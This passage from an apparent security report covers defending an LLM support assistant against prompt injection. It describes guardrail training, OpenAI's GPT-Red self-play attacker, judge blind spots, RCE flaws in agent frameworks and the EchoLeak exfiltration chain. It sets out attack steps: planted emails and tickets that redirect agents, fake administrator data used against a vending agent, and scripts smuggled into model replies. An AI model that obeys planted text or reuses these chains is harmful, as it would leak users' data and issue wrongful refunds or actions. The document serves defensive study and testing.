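From the records of such runs, they assembled 660 tool results containing attacks and 3,070 harmless ones. They trained a small classifier, AgentRedGuard, on 2,823 of these and kept the rest for choosing the threshold and testing. Training took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. Labelling took more care, because if they had labelled every result from an attacked integration as an attack, between a quarter and a half of the attack examples would have been bare confirmations or error messages. A classifier trained that way at the shop might learn to flag confirmations such as "refund recorded"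 as attacks.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the training attacks. Dingeto and Leeney excluded two other attacking models and the Slack, Linear, Salesforce and calendar integrations from the training. They also trained separate versions of the guardrail, each without one of the three main attack types.

| What was new to the guardrail | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| The four integrations, with familiar attackers | 99.2% of 133 |
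| Gemini 3 Flash as the attacker | 90.0% of 90 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as the attacker | 85.5% of 269 |
| One attack type | 81.7% to 88.6%, depending on the type |
| Attacks planted in one integration to cause an action in another | 88.2% of 220 |

AgentRedGuard therefore missed about one in a hundred attacks from the two models that wrote its training data, and between one in ten and one in seven from other attackers. The second range is the better guide for the shop, since its attackers won't be those two models.

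On the same 133 attacks, ProtectAI's detector caught 9.8%, WildGuard caught 1.5%, and Llama Guard 3 and the smaller PromptGuard 2 caught none. ProtectAI's detector also flagged 13.6% of the harmless results. The comparison favours AgentRedGuard, because it was the only one of the five trained on tool results. All five ran at a threshold of 0.5, which may not suit the other four. In Liu's tests, the smaller PromptGuard 2 did far better at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, though on different attacks. A company that installed any of these four guardrails with the default threshold would still have almost no protection against planted text that reads like an ordinary office note.

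AgentRedGuard flagged none of 110 realistic harmless results and one of 404 artificial ones. No flags in 110 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.7%, which would be far too high for the shop. The harmless test results came from the same pool of integrations as the training data, so the test doesn't measure how often the guardrail would flag harmless results from tools it wasn't trained on. To find out, the shop would need to replay several thousand of its own order lookups.

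Dingeto and Leeney also reran scenarios where attacks had worked, with AgentRedGuard checking the tool results. For three target models, the attack success rate fell from 86–88% to about 11%. But the attacker sent the same text both times and could not revise it after the guardrail blocked it. In a separate experiment without a guardrail, an attacker that revised its text after each failure succeeded in 77% of scenarios, compared with 69% for one that repeated the same text. With only 96 scenarios, that difference could be due to chance.

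### Training the model itself

The shop can't retrain a model it rents from another company, but it can report successful attacks to the maker and wait for a new version. The maker turns the attacks into training tasks, rewards the model for completing the user's task without obeying the planted text, and tests the new version on attacks and ordinary work before releasing it.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses attacks on its browser agent to improve the agent's defences. In one attack, an attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks the attacking model had found, and released that version to all users. It also uses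 records of such attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the prompt. OpenAI still thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

OpenAI has since taken this approach much further with GPT-Red, an attacking model that it keeps for internal use. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an announcement from July, gives the main results, and Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the method. GPT-Red trains by self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models improve against each other:

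1. OpenAI takes a task from its ordinary training, such as answering a question from web pages, and selects a defending model.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider's text could enter, such as one web page or email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send out private data.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the attack.
4. Automatic checks reject the final attack if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach.
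5. The defender carries on with its task, with the final attack in place.
6. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender gets one for resisting the attack and finishing the task. Training then adjusts both models.

The reward for finishing the task prevents the defender from doing well by refusing everything. OpenAI uses several defenders because, in early experiments with only one, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6.

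OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers by recreating the scenarios of a public competition in indirect prompt injection. It reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, against 13% for the humans. Much of this advantage may come from trying attacks on the defender first. According to Wallace and colleagues, an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could practise this way. They also caution that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

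GPT-Red also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulation. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Its message included invented data that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. The shop's assistant could be open to the same trick unless the refund tool checks who is making a request.

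### What OpenAI's robustness figures show

OpenAI says that on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red, because the two models may differ in other ways and the older one was probably trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. A smaller controlled experiment by Wallace and colleagues gives better evidence for the method. They trained a defender against different kinds of attacker, and it became most robust when the attacker was learning at the same time.

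OpenAI's other results for GPT-5.6 vary a great deal with the test. All of these figures are the developer's own.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| Planted text that imitates the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | below 4% |
| Human attacks from the competition, replayed | 0%, after correction of one grading error |
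| Strong attacks, task collections and coding tasks left out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

The second row shows a large improvement, because the same kind of attack succeeded against GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time. The attack is closely related to the role confusion that Ye and colleagues studied, and Wallace and colleagues credit them with finding it at about the same time.

The third and fourth rows use the same competition. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack that people had written for it, but GPT-Red could still find new ones that worked. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the remaining success rate at about 3.8% and notes that many attacks would still get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. But OpenAI ran this test without the safeguards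 that surround its models in products, so a real attacker should find it harder.

The last row looks much worse partly because OpenAI chose difficult tests. For one test, it sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Some of the recorded failures may also be labelling or scoring errors. Even so, a buyer who saw only the 0.05% would have a poor idea of how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

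OpenAI acknowledges that robustness is far from solved. GPT-Red has had less training on attacks in images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks. Multi-message attacks matter to the shop because a customer can spend a whole conversation trying to get a refund.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities didn't suffer and that it checked the model for needless refusals, but the announcement gives no figures for either. Before switching to the new model, the shop should replay a few hundred harmless conversations with it. These should include valid refund claims and unusual but genuine instructions from the shop, like the retention script that one refund agent mistook for an injection.

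### When test attacks resemble training attacks

Any of these repairs can do well in a test without helping much against new attacks. Suppose a scan produces 200 successful attacks that are really 20 ideas, each in ten versions. If the shop trains a guardrail on a random half of the attacks and tests it on the other half, the chance that all ten versions of an idea end up in the test half is about one in a thousand. Nearly every idea in the test will also be in the training data, so a high score will mainly show that the guardrail recognises new wordings of old ideas. The shop should keep all the versions of an idea in the same half.

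Attacks from a source left out of training can still share wording with the training data. Dingeto and Leeney chose a small classifier partly because their attacks have recurring features, such as audit notices and certain web addresses. In two of their examples, one for Salesforce and one for email, the attacker's address contains the phrase "compliance-relay". The Salesforce integration was left out of training but Gmail wasn't, so a guardrail could catch the Salesforce attack by recognising a phrase it had learned from emails. This may be one reason AgentRedGuard did better on new integrations than on new attackers.

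Such a result can look convincing. In one of their unsuccessful experiments, a version of the guardrail that read the user's request as well as the tool result detected every attack in the test with no false positives. But when they paired harmless tool results with requests from the attack scenarios, it flagged 80% of them, because it had learned to recognise which requests came from those scenarios. A developer can run the same check by swapping any part of the input that shouldn't affect the verdict.

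In some workflows, the overlap is complete. cdot65's *Guardrail Generation to Red Team Scan*, a guide to Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS security product, has the user create and optimise a guardrail, export its test cases, and attack the application with them. This can confirm that the guardrail is connected properly, but it reveals little about how the guardrail handles attacks that nobody considered when building it.

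OpenAI's tests avoid exact repeats, but GPT-Red generated both training attacks for GPT-5.6 and many of the test attacks. If GPT-Red never produces a kind of attack, it will be missing from both its training and test attacks. The human attacks are therefore a useful addition to the tests, although people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed and couldn't adapt them to it.

### When the judge misses what the guardrail misses

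A judge that uses the same classifier as the guardrail misses the same violations, but even an independent judge misses some of them. Suppose 1,000 attacks each lead the assistant to write a reply that breaks the shop's policy, and an output guardrail blocks 900 of the replies. The other 100 reach the customer. A scanner then passes those 100 replies to an independent judge that misses 10% of violations, so it reports about 90 of them.

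If the judge's errors are unrelated to the guardrail's, the judge reports 90 of the 100 replies, and the measured failure rate is 9%, close to the true 10%. If the judge is the same classifier as the guardrail, with the same input text and threshold, it reports none of them, and the measured rate is zero.

Most real pairs of tools will fall somewhere in between. If *M* is the number of violations the guardrail missed and *q* is the share of those that the judge also misses, then

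reported failures = *M*(1 − *q*)

If each tool misses 10% of all violations and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then *q* = 0.1 + 0.9*ρ*. With independent errors, *q* is 10%. A correlation of 0.3 raises it to 37%, so the judge reports 63 failures instead of 90. Even tools from different companies can have correlated errors if they share training data.

Repeating the scan and repairs doesn't uncover the violations that the scanner missed. Suppose the shop uses the independent judge, repairs all 90 reported failures and runs the same scan again. The report may now show no failures, but the ten attacks that the judge missed still work. With the shared classifier, even the first report shows no failures, so nobody adds any of the 100 missed violations to the training data. Staff can find the missed violations only by reading a sample of the replies that both tools passed.

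Sharing a classifier between a guardrail and a scanner does less damage if the two tools read different text. If the guardrail checks the customer's message and the scanner checks the assistant's reply, the guardrail may let a polite message through while the scanner still flags the promise of a free kettle in the reply.

Dingeto and Leeney checked for a milder form of this problem by having GPT-5.4 rejudge a sample of 178 attempts in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had written the attacks, served as the target and judged the results. Of the 86 attempts that Haiku had marked as failed, GPT-5.4 marked 11 as at least partly successful. It reversed only three verdicts in the other direction, so the attack success rate rose from 52% to 56%. The check shows how much the result depends on the judge, though not which model was right.

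### Companies that sell both kinds of tool

A buyer can now get the attacks, the judge and the guardrail from one company. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and would build Promptfoo's security testing into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running agents. Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI. In June, OpenAI (2026) said it was winding down its Evals product and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement.

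Promptfoo already sold both a scanner and a guardrail before OpenAI bought it. OpenAI now owns the scanner that many companies use to test applications built on its models. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep Promptfoo open source and continue serving its customers. Sacra's investor research, *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, argues that Promptfoo's neutrality was part of its appeal, and that companies using models from several makers now have a reason to prefer another supplier.

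Check Point, a security company that bought the guardrail maker Lakera, is in a similar position. It sells AI Red Teaming for tests before launch and AI Agent Security for live traffic. According to CyberScoop, Lakera claimed a detection rate above 98% and a false positive rate below 0.5%. Waibl and colleagues measured its false positive rate at 14.4% on prompt-injection data. The test data may well explain much of the difference, but a buyer who relied on Lakera's figures would expect far fewer false positives.

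Palo Alto Networks' *Remediation Recommendations for AI Red Teaming Risk Assessment* describes a feature that uses the weaknesses found in a scan to recommend settings for the company's runtime security product.

### Who should grade the repair?

Buying both tools from one company has a real advantage. With separate suppliers, the shop's staff would have to convert the scanner's findings by hand into something the guardrail can use. According to the older Promptfoo page, the company's product regenerates a guardrail's policies in 5 to 15 seconds. The shop could then spend two days testing the new policies on harmless messages and still have the repair live within the week.

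A model's maker can also run tests that outsiders can't. In its work on Atlas, OpenAI let the attacking model read the target's private reasoning, which users don't see. Attacks developed with that information may be harder to resist than those an independent tester would find.

A company that sells both the scanner and the guardrail chooses the attacks, the judge and the threshold for success. It benefits when a scan finds many problems before the customer buys the guardrail and few afterwards. Even if the seller is honest, the second scan can look too good because it reuses attacks that helped to build the guardrail, or because its judge misses the same attacks as the guardrail.

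The shop can reasonably let one company find and repair weaknesses if someone else measures the result. Before the first scan, it should set aside several attack ideas, with all their versions, and never upload them to the seller's system. After the repair, it should run these attacks with a judge that the seller didn't supply. It can check refunds against the payment records and have promises judged by its own staff, or by another company's model with staff checking a sample of the verdicts. Before a large change, such as giving the assistant a new tool, it should also pay an outside tester who sells neither scanners nor guardrails to invent new attacks.

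Held-out attacks gradually lose their value, because once the shop has used the results to adjust a guardrail, those attacks are effectively part of the guardrail's training. AgentRedBench keeps about 20% of its closed scenarios hidden and replaces them with each major version. The same team built AgentRedGuard, so it can independently test other people's guardrails but not its own.

Large developers have begun to invite outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that will independently evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing findings. A kettle shop can't arrange such evaluations, but it can ask who ran the tests in a seller's brochure, who paid for them and whether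 the testers wrote their own attacks.

The shop can then compare the two sets of results. If attack success falls from 10% to zero in the seller's scan but only from 10% to 8% on the held-out attacks, the guardrail has mostly learned to recognise the seller's attacks.

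## What general security tools catch and what they miss

Most of the support assistant is ordinary software: a web page, a database, a ticket store and a refund service. The shop already owns tools that find flaws in such software or limit the damage from them, and many attacks on LLM applications end in one of these parts. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) examined eight kinds of web attack that can pass through a model. They concluded that the flaw usually lies in a component, such as a database or a browser, that acts on the model's output without checking it. The model passes the attacker's influence on to that component. General tools can inspect the component, but they can't determine whether a sentence in a ticket will manipulate the model.

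### Code scanners and the unescaped reply

The code scanners Semgrep and CodeQL both check a program's source against rules that describe common mistakes, but CodeQL can also follow data from one function to the next. This method, called taint analysis, looks for a path from where untrusted data enters the program to where it could do damage.

If the assistant's web page inserts each reply as HTML, a planted ticket can lead the model to include a script in its reply. The customer's browser then runs the script with her login, so the script can read her orders. This is cross-site scripting, a web flaw much older than LLMs. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a demonstration on DeepSeek's chat interface, where a script in the model's reply could read the user's login token. The attacker had encoded the script so it wasn't readable in the request, and told the model to decode it. Securing's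 *New, old and new-old web vulnerabilities in the Era of LLMs* collects reports of similar flaws in open-source LLM applications.

A code scanner can find the flaw in three steps:

1. The developer writes a rule that marks the model's reply as untrusted.
2. The scanner follows the reply through the program, including the function that turns Markdown into HTML.
3. It reports a flaw if the reply reaches the page without passing through a function that makes it harmless.

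Without the rule, the scanner may well miss the flaw. The customer's message comes from a web form, which scanners usually treat as untrusted by default, but the scanner stops tracking the message at the call to the model, where it finds only a request to an outside service and a new piece of text coming back.

The usual fix is output encoding, which makes the browser display characters such as "<" instead of treating them as code. The shop wants bold text and lists in its replies, so it needs a filter that keeps a few permitted HTML tags and removes the rest. The filter should also remove images from outside addresses, because loading them can leak data even without a script.

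The same analysis can trace a model's reply into a database query or an operating-system command. Bright Security, a vendor, points out that a query the model writes at run time never appears in the source code. A code scanner can still flag the line that runs the query, but it can't check what the query will do.

Some flaws consist of missing code. Pattern rules cannot detect errors in business logic, missing authorisation checks or weaknesses that depend on run-time behaviour, according to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026). No line of the refund tool's code is wrong, but the tool has such a flaw because it never checks whether the customer is entitled to a refund.

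Code scanners also make many mistakes on the flaws they are meant to find. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) reviewed 1,080 samples of model-written code and found 61% of them secure. Semgrep's results matched theirs for 65% of the samples and CodeQL's for 61%, no better than labelling every sample secure. Semgrep classed 60% of the samples as secure and CodeQL 80%. Together, these figures imply that Semgrep caught about 56% of the insecure samples and CodeQL about 26%.

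*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran Semgrep's free edition on four WordPress plugins with known flaws. Semgrep found none of those flaws but reported 19 other issues. Better rules might have found more, so a clean result from free rules is weak evidence that code is safe.

### Web scanners and web application firewalls

A dynamic web scanner attacks the running application through its web addresses, sending unusual input and examining the responses. It could discover sensitive information disclosure, such as when changing the order number in an address opens another customer's order.

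The scanner can also find improper output handling, but a model makes this test less reliable. The scanner typically sends a harmless test script and checks whether it appears in the returned page. If the model paraphrases the script or leaves it out, an unsafe page looks safe. The shop should therefore feed prepared replies straight into its display code and scan the result.

A web application firewall compares each incoming request with patterns of known attacks and can limit how many requests a visitor makes. It could reject a script that a customer types into the chat box, or stop an account that sends messages all night. But a planted ticket is written in ordinary English and may not match any attack pattern, and the firewall doesn't check the model's calls to the refund tool because they take place behind it.

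Limits on the number of requests don't stop attacks that need only a few. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* presents AgentDoS, a tool that searches for ordinary-language requests that exhaust an agent's resources. It found 36 previously unknown flaws across 16 of the 20 popular open-source agents tested. The shop should therefore also cap tool calls, running time and spending in each conversation.

### Dependencies, secrets and model files

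For the support assistant, a dependency scanner would probably check an agent framework, a Markdown converter and the ticket search software. The scanner covers part of the supply chain risk, but only after someone has found and published a flaw. It also can't detect when the shop uses a sound package unsafely.

A secret scanner searches code, including old versions, for passwords and access keys. The shop should also run it on system prompts and help pages, because anything in a prompt may end up in a reply. If it finds the payment service's key there, the shop can remove the key before a customer extracts it. The scanner would miss confidential refund rules because they look like any other text.

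Model-file scanners check a newer part of the supply chain. The shop rents its main model, but it may run a small embedding model and a guardrail classifier on its own server. Some models are distributed as pickle files, a Python format that can hold commands as well as data. Loading the file can run those commands, which might steal keys or install other software. A model-file scanner reads the commands without running them and flags suspicious ones, such as one that starts another program. The shop can avoid this danger by choosing a format such as safetensors, which stores a model's numbers and a description of them but no commands.

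A scanner of this kind doesn't show how the numbers in a model file will affect the model's behavior. Someone could train an embedding model to place certain tickets at the top of every search, and its file would pass the scan. A checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, can show whether the file has changed since its maker published it, but it doesn't help if the maker's own copy was already corrupt.

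### Access control, data-loss prevention, sandboxes and logs

Access control is the main general defence against excessive agency, and it also limits disclosure. To restrict the order lookup to a customer's own orders, the shop should take her identity from her login. If the model supplies the customer number instead, someone may prompt it to supply another customer's number.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an attack on a chatbot that wrote its own database queries. The chatbot's database account could read every table and run any command, so an outsider could ask for the whole table of users in plain English. Parameterised queries don't help here, because the model writes the entire command and there is no fixed part to protect. A read-only account restricted to the tables the chatbot needed would have limited the damage.

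In a less obvious attack from the same research, an attacker added a database record that made the chatbot tell later users there were no job postings. Access control wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because many applications let outsiders add records, as the shop does with tickets.

Data-loss prevention searches outgoing messages and files for confidential data. It works best on data with a recognisable format, so it could stop a reply containing a card number. A customer's delivery address is harder to screen, because it is a leak only when it appears in someone else's chat. A reply that paraphrases the system prompt may not match any pattern.

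A sandbox runs a program with restricted access to files, memory and the network. It matters most for applications that run model-written code. The support assistant doesn't run such code, but the shop could still run the assistant's software in a sandbox that blocks connections to unknown addresses, so that a faulty package would have trouble sending data out. The sandbox has to allow connections to the payment service, so it won't stop a wrongful refund.

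An investigation depends on logs, although they don't block anything. An ordinary web log would show that a customer sent a message and received a reply. The shop also needs to record which tickets the search returned, what the model asked each tool to do and what the tool did. These records contain private data, so the shop has to restrict access to them too.

### A permitted refund from a planted ticket

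Suppose a past ticket contains an instruction to refund orders like the one under discussion. A customer asks about a kettle she bought last year. The search retrieves the ticket, and the model requests a refund that the returns policy doesn't allow. The order and the amount pass the refund tool's checks, so the tool issues the refund.

Each general tool would find nothing wrong:

- **Code scanner:** The refund call is correctly written, with an order number and an amount of the right type.
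- **Web scanner and firewall:** The customer's message and the assistant's reply are ordinary text.
- **Dependency, secret and model-file scanners:** No package has a known flaw, no key is exposed and no model file contains a command.
- **Access control:** The order belongs to the customer, and the assistant has permission to issue refunds.
- **Data-loss prevention:** The reply contains nobody else's data.
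- **Sandbox:** The payment service is on the list of permitted connections.
- **Logs:** The entry looks like any other refund.

If the logs link each refund to the tickets in the prompt, staff can later look for tickets that often precede refunds outside the policy. To prevent the payment, somebody who knows the policy has to write the delivery-date check into the refund tool. An ordinary software test, with no model or attack text, can then confirm that the check works. The tester requests a refund for a year-old order directly from the tool, which should refuse it.

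### The tools against the ten risks

An entry in the table means that a group of tools can find or limit some cases of the risk. A dash means that the group does little or nothing to find or limit it.

| Risk | Code and web scanners | Dependency, secret and model-file scanners | Web firewall | Access control and sandbox | Data-loss prevention and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Extra rules trace outside text into prompts | – | Slows repeated attempts | Restrict what a misled model can do | Logs help staff reconstruct the attack |
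| Sensitive information disclosure | Find pages that lack a login check | Find keys in code and prompts | – | Withhold other customers' records | Block data with a recognisable format |
| Excessive agency | Extra rules flag unrestricted tools | – | – | Remove needless powers | Logs show unusual actions |
| Supply chain | – | Find known flaws and commands in model files | Blocks some known exploits | Contain a faulty component | Logs show unexpected connections |
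| Data and model poisoning | – | Find commands in model files but not altered numbers | – | Restrict who can edit help pages | Logs show where a passage came from |
| Unbounded consumption | Find some missing limits | Find known flaws that cause crashes | Caps requests | Cap memory and running time | Logs show rising use |
| Misinformation | – | – | – | – | Logs preserve the reply for correction |
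| Hidden context exposure | Find prompts that the program writes to logs | Find keys in prompts | – | Keep confidential data out of prompts | Block exact copies of marked text |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Custom rules find searches with no customer filter | Find known flaws in the search software | – | Exclude tickets the customer may not read | Logs show what the search returned |
| Improper output handling | Trace replies into pages, queries and commands | Find known flaws in display software | Rejects some scripts that users type | Contain model-written code | Logs show what the application ran |

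The tools address some risks much better than others. For improper output handling, a good code scanner can find the cause, which the shop can then remove. For prompt injection, the tools can inspect the route into the model or limit the damage afterwards, but they don't control how the model responds to the text. For misinformation, they can only keep a log, because they can't check when the parcel will arrive.

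OWASP maps the 2026 risks to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of software weaknesses that code scanners use to label their findings. The shop can therefore file those findings under the OWASP names. But a matching label shows only that the scanner looks for one weakness within a risk, not that it covers the whole risk.

### Code execution flaws in LLM frameworks

Developers often use a framework, such as LangChain or LlamaIndex, to connect a model to data and tools. A flaw in the framework can affect every application built on it. The most serious flaws allow remote code execution (RCE), where an outsider runs code on the application's server. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes LLMSmith, a tool the researchers built and used to search eleven frameworks for such flaws.

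The danger arises when a framework asks a model to write code, for instance to calculate an average from a spreadsheet, and runs the result unchecked. The search worked backwards from that last step:

1. LLMSmith finds functions that run code, such as Python's `exec`.
2. It finds the functions that call them, then the callers of those functions, until it reaches one that application developers use directly.
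3. The researchers check each chain of calls by hand and try to trigger it.

The first two steps are ordinary code analysis, adapted to the way these frameworks call functions. LLMSmith found 51 call chains, 44 of which proved usable for running arbitrary code. PyCG, a general tool for mapping function calls, found only 13 chains, partly because it ran out of time on LangChain and LlamaIndex.

The chains led to 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed RCE and one let an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17. The team received 13 new numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The paper lists no CVE number for three of the 20 flaws, so a dependency scanner that relied on the catalogue would have missed those three.

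Liu and colleagues then tested 51 public applications that might use the vulnerable functions. To check whether an application really ran code, they asked for results that a model can't reliably produce by predicting text, such as the hash of a random string. They successfully attacked 17 applications, of which 16 had RCE flaws and one allowed SQL injection. On 14 of the 17, an attacker could take control of the server.

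The overall success rate of one in three understates the danger to applications that run model-written code. Of the 34 applications where the attacks failed, 13 malfunctioned and 10 couldn't run code. Without those 23, the attacks worked on 17 of 28 applications, or 61%. The team looked for applications that seemed likely to be vulnerable, so the sample wasn't random. The attacks worked far more often when the source code was public, on 14 of 24 applications compared with 3 of 27.

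Isolation made a difference in this test. Auto-GPT had two of the chains but no exploitable flaw, because it ran code in a separate container. But other researchers had earlier found a way out of that container, and Liu and colleagues got past the custom sandbox in another framework, PandasAI. Two of the tested applications ran model-written code in the user's browser, so the code never reached the server.

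### Later searches for flaws in agents and their tools

Newer studies examine agents and the tools they call, not just frameworks. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched agents for places where untrusted text reaches a dangerous operation, and reported 23 CVE numbers.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 open-source agent applications and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities across 19 of them. Of these vulnerabilities, 302 required several tools in sequence. A scan that examined each tool separately could miss such a problem, for example if one tool saved a file from the web and another ran it.

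The models' refusals also hid many of these flaws. The test attacks triggered the flaws 18% of the time before ChainFuzzer revised the attacks and 89% of the time afterwards. So a tester who sees a refusal may conclude that a faulty tool is safe. The shop can avoid this mistake by testing each tool directly, as with the year-old order.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Its system uses taint analysis to find a possible flaw in the code, then writes and revises prompts until an agent triggers the flaw or the system stops. It confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities across 39,884 public code repositories.

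The team also compared VIPER-MCP with two scanners made specifically for MCP servers, using 130 servers with known flaws. The specialised scanners missed 64% and 73% of the vulnerable servers, while VIPER-MCP missed 8%. The comparison favours VIPER-MCP because it had discovered 67 of the 130 itself. Its ten misses involved kinds of flaw that it doesn't look for, so they must be among the other 63 servers, of which it missed 16%. The specialised scanners would have missed at least 25% and 44% of those 63, even if every vulnerable server they caught was among them.

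One of the specialised scanners judged tools mainly by their descriptions. A buyer can learn from a description that a tool writes files, but not that its code passes a file name to a system command. A scanner made for AI can therefore miss an ordinary flaw that taint analysis would find.

### EchoLeak

The Copilot leak that Microsoft patched in May 2025 is known as EchoLeak. It combined prompt injection with ordinary web weaknesses. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describe how researchers at Aim Security did it:

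1. They sent an email containing instructions for Copilot, and Microsoft's injection filter failed to stop it.
2. Copilot later retrieved the email while answering the user, followed the instructions and gathered confidential data from elsewhere in the organisation.
3. Copilot put the data into the address of an image in its reply. Microsoft had a filter for such links, but the filter missed one way of writing them.
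4. The browser requested the image automatically. The page's content security policy, which lists the addresses a page may load from, allowed the request because it went to a Microsoft service. That service then passed the data on to the outside address.

The first two steps depend on a language model. The others depend on an incomplete link filter and an approved service that forwards requests, and a web security tester could have found both without a prompt injection. The shop can run a similar test by putting an outside image into a prepared reply and checking whether the browser requests it. If the display code removes all such images, an attacker can't use this route, whatever the model writes.

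Microsoft gave the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. The attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests. The research service itself sent the request that carried the data, so the user's browser and the company's own monitoring might have no record of it. The shop runs its own tools and can log their connections, but a company that rents a complete assistant would have to get those records from the supplier.

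### Adding prompts to code scanners and firewalls

Makers of general security tools have begun to add checks for LLM applications. *Detect vulnerabilities in LLM applications with Datadog’s AI-native SAST* (Green and Shah) describes a code scanner that uses language models to interpret code and then verifies the possible flaws it finds. To detect prompt injection, the scanner traces outside text into model calls. To detect excessive agency, it looks for code paths that give an agent unrestricted tools. It also flags code that writes the system prompt to a log, which can cause hidden context exposure.

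Datadog lists at least one check for each of the ten OWASP risks, but some of the checks cover very little. For misinformation, the scanner looks for model output without a disclaimer or attribution, but an invented delivery date is still wrong when it comes with a disclaimer.

The injection check could well flag the support assistant's main function, because a customer's message has to reach the model. No cleaning function can make that message safe the way a parameterised query makes an order number safe. The shop could still use the findings as a list of places where outside text enters a prompt.

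Language models can also help find missing checks in ordinary code. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, a model-based reviewer found three of the four plugin flaws that Semgrep missed, with a detection rate of up to 63%. Veracode's *Managing LLM Code Security at Scale with Hybrid SAST* agrees that such reviewers can notice a missing ownership check, but warns that they overlook simple flaws that rule-based scanners reliably catch and that their results can change from one scan to the next. Veracode sells a combination of the two methods, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the shop could easily check whether results change by scanning the same code five times.

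Web security companies are making similar changes. StackHawk's web scanner now checks for LLM risks, and Akamai sells a Firewall for AI. Meiri (2026) of Akamai argues in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that attackers increasingly probe an application's tools and the limits of its guardrails before they attack, so a defender who detects the probing can stop the later stages.

A firewall that inspects prompts is a guardrail, so the shop should test its recall and false positive rate like any other guardrail's. If the firewall sits at the edge of the application, it can check chat messages and replies. It may also check a planted ticket when the attacker submits it, but not when the search retrieves the ticket months later.

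### The claim that scanners miss over 80% of LLM risks

DryRun Security (2025), which sells an AI-based code scanner, announced in a December press release that traditional code scanners miss 80% of LLM application risks ("over 80%" in the headline). DryRun attributes the figure to its own analysis and testing of OWASP's 2025 list, but doesn't name the scanners, give the number of flaws or define a miss. The figure may be a count of categories, since eight of OWASP's ten would be exactly 80%, but DryRun doesn't say so.

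SecurityBrief US, a trade publication, traces the figure to a DryRun report called "Building Secure AI Applications". It describes the figure as the share of vulnerabilities in LLM applications that traditional tools missed, whereas the press release refers to "LLM-specific vulnerabilities". These claims differ because LLM applications also contain ordinary flaws. A scanner designed to find SQL injection will naturally do badly if it is tested only on flaws specific to LLMs.

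The percentage of flaws a scanner misses depends heavily on the mix of flaws. Suppose a code scanner catches 60% of ordinary flaws and none that lie only in the model's behaviour. It misses 80% of an application's flaws if a third of them are ordinary, and 55% if three quarters are.

A code scanner without special rules plausibly misses most LLM-specific flaws, but DryRun's press release provides no way to check the number. The figure also covers only code scanners, not access control, sandboxes or spending limits, which can reduce the harm from several of the same risks. The MCP comparison suggests that a company could lose protection if it replaced its general tools with AI-specific ones.

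### Limiting harm without detecting the attack

Some specialists would rather contain an injection than detect it. Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros, who lead OWASP's 2026 list, advise developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can trick, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. They recommend strengthening the software around the model so that a compromised model can do little damage.

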